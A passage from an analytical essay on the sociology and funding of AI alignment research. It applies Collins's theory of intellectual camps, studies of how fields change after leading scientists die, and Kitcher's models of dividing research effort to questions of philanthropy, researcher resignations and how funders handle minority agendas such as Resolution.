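*PSA* leaves the institute off its short list of groups working directly on aligning superintelligence. The list includes one probable newcomer, Sequent, which had been announced the day before. If theory is losing support, then under the rule the remaining theorists should be uniting around a joint programme, but there is little sign of that.

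A defender could answer that theoretical work hasn't lost support in absolute terms. Suppose, with invented figures, that theorists received $5 million out of $50 million in 2020 and $10 million out of $1 billion in 2026. Their budget would have doubled while their share fell from 10% to 1%. Collins writes about positions "losing material support", which suggests that the budget matters. But he expects mergers because attention is scarce, and attention depends more on the share. The rule therefore gives opposite answers depending on whether we use budget or share.

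Evidence about what works explains the decline of theory at least as well as money does. *What just happened?* severely criticizes the AI companies' influence on alignment, yet it concedes two large points to the people who wanted to work on existing methods: that events have vindicated Christiano on the speed of takeoff, and that developers have made their progress without a new theory of intelligence. It also cites an OpenAI experiment in which people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times its size.

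Some researchers have also concluded that the problem is easier than they had thought. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Others have long doubted the merits of theoretical work. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* was deeply sceptical of abstract work on decision theory, but found the main alternatives inadequate too.

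Money and merit are hard to separate because each leads to the other. Training on human feedback made models more useful, useful models earned revenue, and revenue paid for more people to improve the training. Funders also try to pick promising work, so when a camp grows after a large grant, the new recruits may have been drawn by the same results that impressed the funder, not by the money.

The split in interpretability research is ambiguous in the same way. The field had already attracted many newcomers and strong company support when its researchers began to divide between reverse-engineering and pragmatic work in 2025. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its AI safety spending that year. A supporter of Collins could say that a successful position split to fill new places.

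The Google DeepMind team changed direction after its own tests of sparse autoencoders went badly, and those results are enough to explain the change. The two sides also share employers, fellowships and benchmarks, and a researcher can move between them by starting a different project, so neither is a camp. Supporting Collins's explanation would require evidence that they would have parted even if sparse autoencoders had passed the tests. One sign would be that they stayed divided after better experiments had settled which method worked.

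### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money that could follow. The company's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion at the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November. Employees' pledges, together with company matches of up to three shares for each one pledged, come to about $70 billion at the same price. The seven founders have separately promised 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but they can legally change their minds.

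Little of this money is available yet. Most employees may have to wait until 17 May 2027, 180 days after 18 November, to sell or give away most of their shares. The founders may have to wait until 18 November 2027 for some of theirs. Either restriction could end earlier, after the company reports certain quarterly results. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for giving, and employees can leave shares in donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for paying out.

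Much of the money will probably go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare, but even a small fraction would be large for alignment research. If 1% of the $144 billion from the first two sources went to the field over ten years, it would add $144 million a year, about two-fifths of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025.

According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, likely recipients include groups that test models, do alignment research or propose practical regulation. Probably little will reach PauseAI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which want development to stop. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Another possible explanation is that the funder and many Anthropic employees think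 her strategy would fail.

If the rule holds, the camp that receives most of this money should split, though we can't tell from the rule what it would split over. It might be whether to accept the money at all. METR says it takes no donations from AI companies or their executives, while Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from the large companies. Groups that depend on Anthropic's wealth and groups that refuse it could become rivals if they began to hire different people and meet in different places.

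A single dominant funder could prevent that. Rival factions that need the same patron have a reason to stay on good terms, as they did in Islamic Spain, and a faction that offends the patron may have no other source of money. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it provides a large share of the field's philanthropic funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It may be becoming less dominant, as Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*.

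About half of Anthropic's staff, some 2,600 people, take part in its donation programme. If they each choose where to give, alignment could come to resemble Germany in Fichte's time, with many patrons, so that researchers who quarrel with one could turn to another. If most of them follow the advice of Coefficient Giving, which seeks outside donors able to give more than $250,000 a year, the field could have far more money but still, in effect, only one patron.

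### Predictions that could fail

The table lists three predictions derived from the rule, using the five tests for a camp. The $700 million figure is about twice what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025.

| Prediction | Date | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The network around Coefficient Giving splits into at least two opposed groups that each pass all five tests | End of 2030 | Coefficient Giving spends over $700 million a year on AI safety from 2027 to 2030, but only one group passes |
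| If paid posts in alignment theory become scarcer, separate theory groups merge or adopt a joint programme | End of 2029 | Posts fall by at least a third from their 2026 level, but the number of separate programmes does not fall |
| Camps that receive more of the new money split more often than camps that receive less | End of 2030 | People who want development stopped receive little of it but split at least as often as the richer camps |

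The first prediction could most easily come true by accident, because camps also split over personal quarrels and surprising results. The third is a harder test because it compares camps that will all see the same advances in AI. None of the predictions tests whether a position can last for generations, and Collins's historical examples took decades. If they fail by 2030, that would therefore be stronger evidence against using the rule to plan grants than against his account of the past.

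Changes in Anthropic's share price could help to separate the effects of money from those of merit, because the price can move for reasons unrelated to alignment research. The charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledges, would be worth about $136 billion at $83 a share and $156 billion at $95. If the price halved and stayed low for several years, and groups that relied on donated shares then merged while similar groups with other donors stayed separate, that would be much better evidence for Collins's rule than anything in the field's history so far.

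## What happens when a leading figure dies or leaves

Collins's theory suggests two opposite effects when a camp loses its best-known member, even if it keeps its money. Followers lose someone who gave them confidence and contacts, so their work should suffer. But the loss also opens a place at the centre of attention, as happened for Schopenhauer once philosophers turned against Hegel. The physicist Max Planck put the second point more bluntly, writing that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

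### 452 early deaths

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, used the life sciences to test Planck's remark. They began with 12,935 elite scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen for achievements such as large grants, many citations or membership of a national academy. Between 1975 and 2003, 452 of them died while still active in research. The median age at death was 61, and 185 of the deaths were sudden.

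Azoulay and colleagues studied what happened to scientists' subjects after they died. They started with the articles that each scientist's laboratory had published in the five years before the death. For each article, they found others on similar topics using an algorithm from PubMed, a database of medical research. The algorithm compares keywords, titles and abstracts, and does not use citations or collaborations. Each set of related articles counted as a subfield. They compared the dead scientists' 3,076 subfields with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive, because research topics fade even without a death. In both groups, output was already falling by the year of the death or, for the living, the matching year.

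The table shows how output in a scientist's subfields changed after the scientist died, relative to output in the subfields of living scientists. It excludes the dead scientist's own articles. "Outsiders" are people who had never co-written an article with the scientist.

| Articles | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| By all authors | +5% (could be chance) |
| By former collaborators | −21% |
| By outsiders | +8.6% |
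| By outsiders, among the most-cited 1% of all articles | +38% |
| By outsiders, among the least-cited quarter | −3% (could be chance) |

Both effects grew over time. Five years after a death, the outsiders' extra articles fully made up for the ones that collaborators were no longer writing.

### Why outsiders waited

After a leading scientist died, most of the growth in the subfield came from people who had done little or no earlier work in it, rather than from the scientist's established competitors. These newcomers took up the subfield's main questions but used newer ideas and cited work from elsewhere, and they seldom overturned its accepted beliefs.

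This only partly supports Collins's theory. A vacancy attracts newcomers, but here they did not found a rival school. The subfields were also much smaller than the schools he describes, averaging 76 articles each when the leading figure died, so a school could lose several and survive.

Azoulay and colleagues favour the explanation that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a living star. Outsiders' output rose by 13% after the death of a scientist with an above-average citation record, but by only 4%, which could be chance, after the death of a less-cited one. Azoulay and colleagues also considered whether the stars had used their power to keep outsiders away, but too few had held such power to explain the results. Only three of the 452 had sat on a grant panel of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in the five years before they died, and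 another three had edited journals. The evidence for reluctance comes from the timing of outsiders' arrival, and the outsiders were not asked why they had stayed away. They may have feared a fight or expected the star to solve the interesting problems first.

Surviving collaborators seem to help keep outsiders out. After the death of a more eminent star, outsiders' output rose by 14% when few or none of the star's collaborators had recently sat on NIH panels. When more of them had, it fell by 8%, though the fall could be chance. Outsiders' output also rose less when a subfield's articles were closely alike (7%, compared with 22% in looser subfields) or when its members mostly wrote papers with each other. Azoulay and colleagues treat these comparisons as suggestive, because many of the differences are statistically weak and the subfields may have differed in other ways.

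Alignment has several of these features. Its researchers are close-knit, and a few funders and fellowship programmes decide much of what happens. If the pattern carries over, a leading figure's death might bring in few new ideas, because that person's friends would still choose who gets grants and fellowship places.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against assuming that their finding carries over to other fields. They expect insiders to take over after a death in fields that need expensive equipment, and newcomers to enter more easily where people work alone or in very small groups. They leave open what happens in industry. Alignment includes both lone theorists and company teams that spend heavily on computing, so a death in agent foundations could have quite different effects from a death on a team that trains large models.

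The result also does not show that science would be better off without its stars. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so their extra articles replaced work they would have done elsewhere. In the working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long", but thought it unlikely that stars do more harm than good overall.

### Collaborators and heirs

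In 2010, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the co-authors of 112 eminent scientists who had died unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The drop was largest for those whose research was closest to the dead scientist's. Whether the two had worked near each other mattered less, although Collins would have expected physical closeness to matter more. These results suggest that the co-authors mainly lost a source of ideas.

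After George Herbert Mead died in 1931, a determined successor, Herbert Blumer, made his theory a lasting position in sociology when it might have remained a set of lecture notes. Mead, a philosopher at Chicago, argued that people acquire a self by learning to see themselves as others see them. He never published a book setting out this theory, and an editor compiled the best-known account of it, *Mind, Self, and Society*, largely from students' notes. Blumer, who took over Mead's course and later taught Collins, named the approach "symbolic interactionism" in 1937 and went on teaching it at Chicago and then at Berkeley.

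Blumer also changed the ideas he inherited from Mead. Clark McPhail and Cynthia Rexroat argued in 1979 that Mead's views on method were much closer to experimental science than Blumer's were. Mead had died and could not dispute Blumer's version. A position can therefore gain recruits after its founder's death while moving away from the founder's views, and counting only the recruits will not show that change.

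### Scientists whom the Nazis dismissed

The Nazi dismissals harmed the students left behind but did not end most of the dismissed scientists' careers. In 2012 Fabian Waldinger studied established physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts, and found no evidence that they published less after losing colleagues from their department, even very eminent ones.

In a 2016 study, Waldinger found that departments as a whole were still producing less decades after losing scientists, partly because they had hired weaker people since. Together, these findings suggest that a leading figure matters more to a department's students and future recruits than to its established staff. An alignment team might therefore seem unharmed for a few years after its leader left, before it became clear that the team had stopped attracting good people.

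Many of the dismissed scientists started again abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger (2014) compared American patents in the fields of émigré chemists with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by Americans rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, mainly because new people entered them. The Soviet mathematicians had the opposite effect on some of their American competitors. Perhaps chemistry could expand more easily because industry could pay for it, while the number of jobs in mathematics was almost fixed.

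### Why leaving a company is different

Alignment research is young, so its leading figures have mostly changed jobs rather than died. Someone who leaves a company can take colleagues along and start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did. They can also keep their reputation and continue to discourage outsiders from entering their subject. If newcomers stay away because they are reluctant to challenge a living star, a resignation shouldn't bring many of them in.

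People who leave can also fall silent. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused. After Vox reported the terms, OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the promise. A former employee's silence before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they agreed with the company.

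### The end of Superalignment

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023, it promised the team 20% of its computing power, according to Lawfare. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the team's co-leaders, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately. Leike said the team had been struggling to get the computing power it needed.

Leike joined Anthropic that month. He announced that his new team would work on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, on weak-to-strong generalisation and on automating alignment research, all of which was close to his previous work. Sutskever co-founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, that June. Fortune (2024) reported that by August eight more researchers concerned with the safety of very capable systems had also left OpenAI, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu and the OpenAI co-founder John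 Schulman. These four went to Anthropic, though Schulman left after about six months for a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief.

Most of the team's members and their research agenda stayed in the field after OpenAI lost the team. This looks more like the case of the German émigrés than the deaths Azoulay and colleagues studied. The leaders were still alive, eminent and working on much the same problem, so there was no obvious vacancy for outsiders to fill.

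No stable group filled the vacancy inside OpenAI. A later team, Mission Alignment, which Gizmodo describes as the apparent successor, disbanded in February 2026. A company can decide not to refill a post or to use the computing power for something else, whereas no manager can close a biologist's subfield after the biologist dies.

The move probably also made the camps less distinct. Researchers who had learned their methods at OpenAI were now working beside people who had left it four years earlier over a disagreement about safety. If Collins is right that rivals sharpen each other's ideas, putting them at one employer loses some of that benefit, even if each of them is happier there.

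### The resignations of 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon had spent three years working on how to train AI models. He did not lead an alignment agenda, so his departure can't show what happens to a line of alignment research when its leader leaves.

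His resignation mattered because of the audience it reached, which included two senior researchers who were staying at Anthropic and publicly agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team, wrote that the more senior employees were more worried. People who depend on a company salary may keep their disagreements private, but his exit seems to have made it easier for others to speak.

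Coxon's audience is still not a school, because readers who found him convincing would have to look to somebody else for a research problem or a job. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the danger. Coxon also decided to leave the industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

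David Robinson gave a more specific argument when he resigned from OpenAI. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026), and he wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. In Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he says that OpenAI's method of releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. Robinson was rejecting the assumption behind much of the company teams' work, that developers can find and repair failures in time. He could become an opponent of that camp, but only if he or someone else builds a research programme on the objection.

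Joe Benton's move is easier to interpret because he said where he was going. Benton, whom Hubinger had managed on Anthropic's safety team, left in late August to join METR. He explains in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he doubts governments will restrain AI development while only the companies can see what they are building. He still agreed with Hubinger about the danger but had changed his mind, or at least his priorities, about where to work on it.

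### Bengio's call

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, published an open letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, asking them to leave their employers.

Bengio admits there are good reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that company researchers have. He thinks these don't outweigh the harm of taking part in a race, and that the companies' safety work sometimes gives way to shipping the next model. Researchers who leave could join LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Because his letter recruited people as well as making a moral appeal, it is more likely to produce a new group than Coxon's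 warning was.

If many worried researchers accept, the companies will be left with people who worry less or who believe more strongly in working from inside. Those who left would join organisations where almost everyone had made the same choice. Both sides could then become more like Collins's fortresses, with fewer people like Hubinger who criticise a company while working there. But a well-funded nonprofit with its own technical approach would give the field an alternative that doesn't depend on the companies or on Coefficient Giving.

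### What data would show a new direction

Someone could adapt the design of Azoulay and colleagues to resignations by matching each leading researcher who left a company or an agenda with a similar researcher who stayed. They would define the leaver's subject from the text of papers written before the departure, not from the Shallow Review's changing headings. They would then count papers on that subject by former colleagues and by outsiders over the five years after the departure, and check whether the outsiders cited the leaver, brought in new methods and attracted readers.

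Three complications would need separate treatment:

- People choose when to resign, and may do so because their research is going badly. Output that was already falling before the departure would be a warning sign.
- Some leavers, such as Leike, continue the same work elsewhere, while others change subject or stop publishing. Averaging them together would hide any effect.
- Companies don't publish everything. Job histories would help to show whether a group had shrunk or had only stopped writing papers.

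The small number of cases is a bigger obstacle. With 452 deaths, the 8.6% rise in outsiders' output had a standard error of about three percentage points. If alignment had 20 suitable departures and the data were equally noisy, the standard error would be nearly five times as large, since √(452/20) is about 4.8. Outsiders' output would then have to rise by roughly 30% before anyone could be confident that the rise wasn't due to chance. For some years, careful histories of single departures will probably be more useful than an average, particularly if the historian also asks newcomers why they had not entered the subject before.

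## Whether funders should keep minority agendas alive

A research agenda can lose its leader, its money or its recruits for reasons unrelated to whether it would have worked. Funders can prevent some of these losses by paying for work that most experts expect to fail. Whether that is a good use of money depends partly on how researchers should divide themselves between a promising method and a less promising one, a problem that philosophers of science have studied with mathematical models.

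### Why people who agree should still split up

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and they all agree that X-rays are more likely to succeed. Being rational, they all choose X-rays, and they never find the structure because only guesswork could have revealed it.

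The chemists' mistake is to ignore diminishing returns. The tenth person to join a method usually adds less than the first. In one version of the model, Kitcher gave a method's chance of success with n researchers as

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that the two methods never both succeed. If there are N researchers in all, the best number to assign to the first method is

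n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are ten researchers, the first method has p = 0.6, the second has p = 0.3, and k is 0.3 for both. The formula gives 6.2, so six people should use the first method and four the second.

| Researchers on the first method | On the second | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 57% |
| 8 | 2 | 68% |
| 6 | 4 | 71% |
| 5 | 5 | 70% |

Four people are then working on what they consider the worse method. Kitcher thinks this can be reasonable if they care more about the community finding the answer than about being right themselves. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and later evidence showed that the continents do move.

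The same numbers show when an unlikely method stops being worth trying. With ten researchers, it is worth assigning even one to the second method only if its p is above about 4%. With 20 researchers, the threshold falls to about 0.2%, because the twentieth person adds almost nothing to the first method. A bigger field can therefore justify trying less promising methods, as long as its favourite method really is running out of useful work.

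Real methods can overlap, though. Suppose the second method has a 30% chance of working, but there is a 25% chance that both methods work. The second method then adds only 5 percentage points to the chance that at least one works.

### Leaving the split to researchers

Researchers might divide themselves sensibly without help from funders. Kitcher supposed that they want a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A less crowded method then becomes attractive even if it is less likely to work. In the example above, prize-seekers would settle with eight on one method and two on the other, which gives the group a 68% chance of success. They do better than the high-minded chemists, though not as well as possible.

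In 2003 the philosopher Michael Strevens used similar reasoning to defend the scientific practice of giving nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. He argued that a second discovery of the same thing is worth little to society, so it makes sense for rewards to draw most researchers to the programme most likely to succeed while leaving some incentive to try another.

These models assume that scientists know who is working on what and how likely each method is to succeed. Michael Weisberg writes in *Division of Cognitive Labor* that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions and got qualitatively different results. Alignment researchers don't know each method's chance of success, and they can't see all the work inside companies.

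Weisberg and Muldoon also built a model in which scientists explore an unknown landscape of possible approaches, and those who avoid approaches others have tried do well. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, identified errors in that work and argued that seeking novel approaches need not be the best strategy. A funder therefore needs a better reason to support an agenda than that it is unusual.

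Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that institutions inside and outside science can also divide a field's effort, so the field doesn't have to rely on ambition to do so. In alignment, those institutions include grantmakers.

### How long to keep both methods going

In 2010 Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who repeatedly choose between two methods without knowing which is better. Each sees the results of some colleagues and uses whichever method looks better so far. If everyone sees everyone's results, the whole group can drop the better method after a few unlucky results, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake.

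Zollman's historical example was stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, most researchers gave up on a bacterial cause. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

Zollman found that scientists keep both methods going for longer if they share less information or start with more extreme beliefs. But a group that shares less and also starts with more extreme beliefs may never agree on the better method. He concluded that a field needs diversity only temporarily.

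Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that sharing less information helps only in a narrow range of cases, mainly when there are few researchers, each experiment produces little data and the methods are almost equally good. Zollman (2025) now describes the relationship between networks and beliefs as quite complex.

Alignment may fall within that range, since it has few researchers and noisy tests, but nobody can measure how close its rival methods are. The broader idea that temporary diversity helps has held up better across models. A funder can act on that idea by giving a minority group a few years of secure funding, without discouraging the group from reading its rivals' results.

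### The case for letting agendas die

Spreading money too thinly can leave every agenda too small to succeed. Kitcher considered this in a second version of his model, where a method makes little progress until it has a critical mass of people. Suppose the two methods have the same prospects as before, but each needs ten researchers to reach its full potential. Putting all ten people on the first method gives a 60% chance of success, while an even split gives 45%. One person working alone on the second method reaches less than 3% of its potential, so funding one person on each of ten agendas could easily produce nothing.

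Kitcher suggests that several people should switch together in such cases, as happens when the head of a laboratory changes direction and takes the graduate students along. A funder following this suggestion would either pay for a small team or not fund the agenda at all.

Urgency can also favour concentrating on one approach. Kitcher found that dividing work between rival theories becomes less attractive if acting immediately on the likelier one is valuable enough. People who expect superintelligence within a few years could reasonably say they are in that position. But a short deadline leaves less time to rebuild an abandoned approach if the favourite fails.

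Funders should let some minority agendas end. By the 1790s, only a handful of chemists, including Joseph Priestley, were still trying to save phlogiston, the substance that burning materials supposedly released. Kitcher thinks it did no harm that they tried every remaining way to defend the theory. A modern institute devoted to saving phlogiston would be harder to justify, because its staff would have jobs to protect and could always find a reason for another grant. The medieval schools similarly kept their professorships for centuries without advancing their arguments.

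Collins's law also implies that money may not save a surplus school. Funders can pay salaries, but they can't make ambitious students devote their careers to a position that everyone else ignores. If the students go elsewhere, the school ends when its last members retire, however well they are paid.

This is a good objection to trying to make every agenda prominent, but keeping some researchers competent in an agenda is a more modest aim. Collins argues that only a few positions can be prominent at once, in the sense that people across the field follow their arguments and feel they have to answer them. Competence requires only that some people can still use the agenda's methods, explain where earlier attempts failed and train newcomers if the evidence changes. A small group could do this for ten years while most of the field paid no attention.

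Neural networks are an encouraging example. In 2004, when most AI researchers preferred other methods, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR began funding a small programme on them, led by Geoffrey Hinton. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun also took part, and all three were well placed when faster computers and larger datasets made neural networks successful. But we remember this programme because its subject succeeded. A fair estimate of what such grants achieve would also include the small programmes that led nowhere.

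Collins would add that researchers become discouraged when nobody notices them. This is a drawback of keeping a group small, and a funder can reduce it by paying for regular visits to larger hubs.

### How funders choose now

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, planned in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. Most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and staff invited the promising ones to send full proposals.

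The call listed 21 research areas. Staff marked eight as favourites and set a high bar for three: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". They acknowledged that the list favoured areas their evaluators knew. They also thought it quite possible that no current approach would be sufficient for superintelligence, in which case moonshots would be most useful. A high bar may still make sense, because weak conceptual work is hard to distinguish from good work. But it means the call offers little protection if the majority is wrong.

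*AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research rather than applications, so a minority group may first have to get a staff member's attention. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invited founders to start ambitious projects on critical problems "that no one owns", which may bring in less familiar ideas. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world evaluate AI safety grants.

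Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a broader approach with its Alignment Project, which offered grants of up to £1 million. AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists open problems by academic discipline, from most theoretical to most empirical, and invites relevant projects on other problems. AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff shortlisted 101 based on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, under AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60.

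The Alignment Project's winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study incentives, and physicists at Stanford who want to make training more predictable. The project is therefore good at bringing in people from outside the existing camps, but less useful for keeping an agenda alive. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the awards in February 2026. It put the fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and promised a second round. But AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

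Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million through 89 grants in 2025, by the bulletin's estimate. Several recommenders each estimate how valuable further money would be to each applicant. Each recommender directs part of the budget, software turns their estimates into proposed grants, and the funders make the final decision. The fund designed this process to favour projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

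The effect on unpopular work can be large. Suppose there are six recommenders, and each has an independent 20% chance of strongly supporting an unusual project. There is a 74% chance that at least one will support it, but less than a 2% chance that at least four will. Bad projects benefit in the same way, and recommenders who share friends and assumptions won't be independent. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in 2026, uses the same process but plans four rounds a year and expects to give $20 million that year.

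AE Studio uses profits from its consulting business to test what it calls neglected approaches. In one project, it tries to make a model represent itself and others more similarly, in the hope that this will make the model less deceptive. Funding its own research lets the company start work that no grantmaker likes, but its leaders then decide what counts as promising.

Other calls target a particular gap. One is *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's joint call with Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others for research on how AI agents belonging to different people interact.

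These sources of money could still fail together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and donors who work at the leading AI companies all have much of their wealth tied to AI. If AI company valuations collapsed, a group funded by several of these donors might lose them all at once. Having enough cash for the next few years would protect the group better than having many funders.

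### Five questions for a funder

A funder considering a minority agenda could ask these questions in order.

1. Is the agenda distinct? It should rest on an assumption that the majority rejects or ignores. A new name for familiar work provides no insurance.
2. Would it matter if the majority is wrong? The funder should describe how the favoured methods might fail, then check that this agenda could still succeed and that developers could use its results in time.
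3. Can it recruit? One good sign is a capable newcomer who chose the agenda over a similar job elsewhere.
4. What is the smallest viable group? The answer should include computing power and a second person who could take over from the leader.
5. What result would end support? The funder should write this down before paying, and ask at least one opponent of the agenda whether the test is fair.

If an agenda is not distinct or not important, it has to compete for money on its ordinary merits. If it is both but can't recruit, the funder could pay its members to record their methods, code and failed attempts. That costs much less than a permanent team and would give a later group somewhere to start.

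### Applying the questions to Resolution

Resolution, a nonprofit that started in June 2026 under the name Sequent, uses mathematical theory as well as experiments. In July, Coefficient Giving committed up to $160 million to it, and Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the decision took six weeks. The grant makes it hard to argue that alignment theory as a whole is losing funding.

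Resolution's agenda differs from most work at AI companies. Resolution doubts that the companies' experiments can provide enough confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system. It wants to provide that confidence through several theoretical and experimental approaches, and admits that all of them could fail.

It differs less clearly from other theoretical work. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) also wants assurances that people can analyse in advance, though it models its work on cryptography and concentrates on exact definitions and mechanisms with guarantees. Both groups may depend on finding mathematical descriptions of safety that fit real systems. If that proves impossible, both could fail, so funding both would provide less insurance than it seems to.

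Resolution's work would matter a great deal if methods that work on current models fail on more capable ones. But Resolution thinks superintelligence might arrive within a few years, which would leave little time to prove something useful and persuade developers to adopt it.

Resolution will probably be able to hire, because it pays well above nonprofit and academic rates, though it doesn't match the shares that leading AI companies offer. But high pay makes recruitment weaker evidence that people believe in the approach. A funder should also find out whether the new staff were already working on alignment theory elsewhere. If they were, Resolution may be growing by taking staff from smaller groups whose ideas differ from its own.

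The grant is much larger than a minimum viable group needs. If ten researchers cost $500,000 each per year, including computing, the grant's guaranteed $108 million would support them for more than 21 years. Most of the money therefore pays for speed and scale, so the case for insurance alone can't justify a grant this large.

Resolution makes a separate argument for scale, saying that AI systems can now make real progress on theory and that keeping pace with the companies requires a critical mass of researchers and a lot of computing power. If so, its prospects resemble Kitcher's second model, and a tenth of the money would buy much less than a tenth of the benefit. Nobody knows yet whether alignment theory works like that. Producing proofs that a computer can check should get much faster with more computing power, but choosing the right thing to prove may not.

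The conditions for ending support are the least satisfactory part. The remaining $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs, and the announcement doesn't tie it to any research result. Resolution also says it will use the grant to make progress or to find obstacles that show why alignment is hard. Knowing about such obstacles could be very valuable, but if finding them counts as success, almost any outcome could justify another grant.

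Coefficient Giving could set a harder test before renewing its funding. For example, Resolution's researchers might have until the end of 2028 to predict failures in models they had not yet examined, and have to do better than a team with the same budget that used only standard tests. If they failed twice, the funder could reduce the project to about ten people with several years of funding. That would preserve the expertise without paying for a large organisation whose main approach had not worked.
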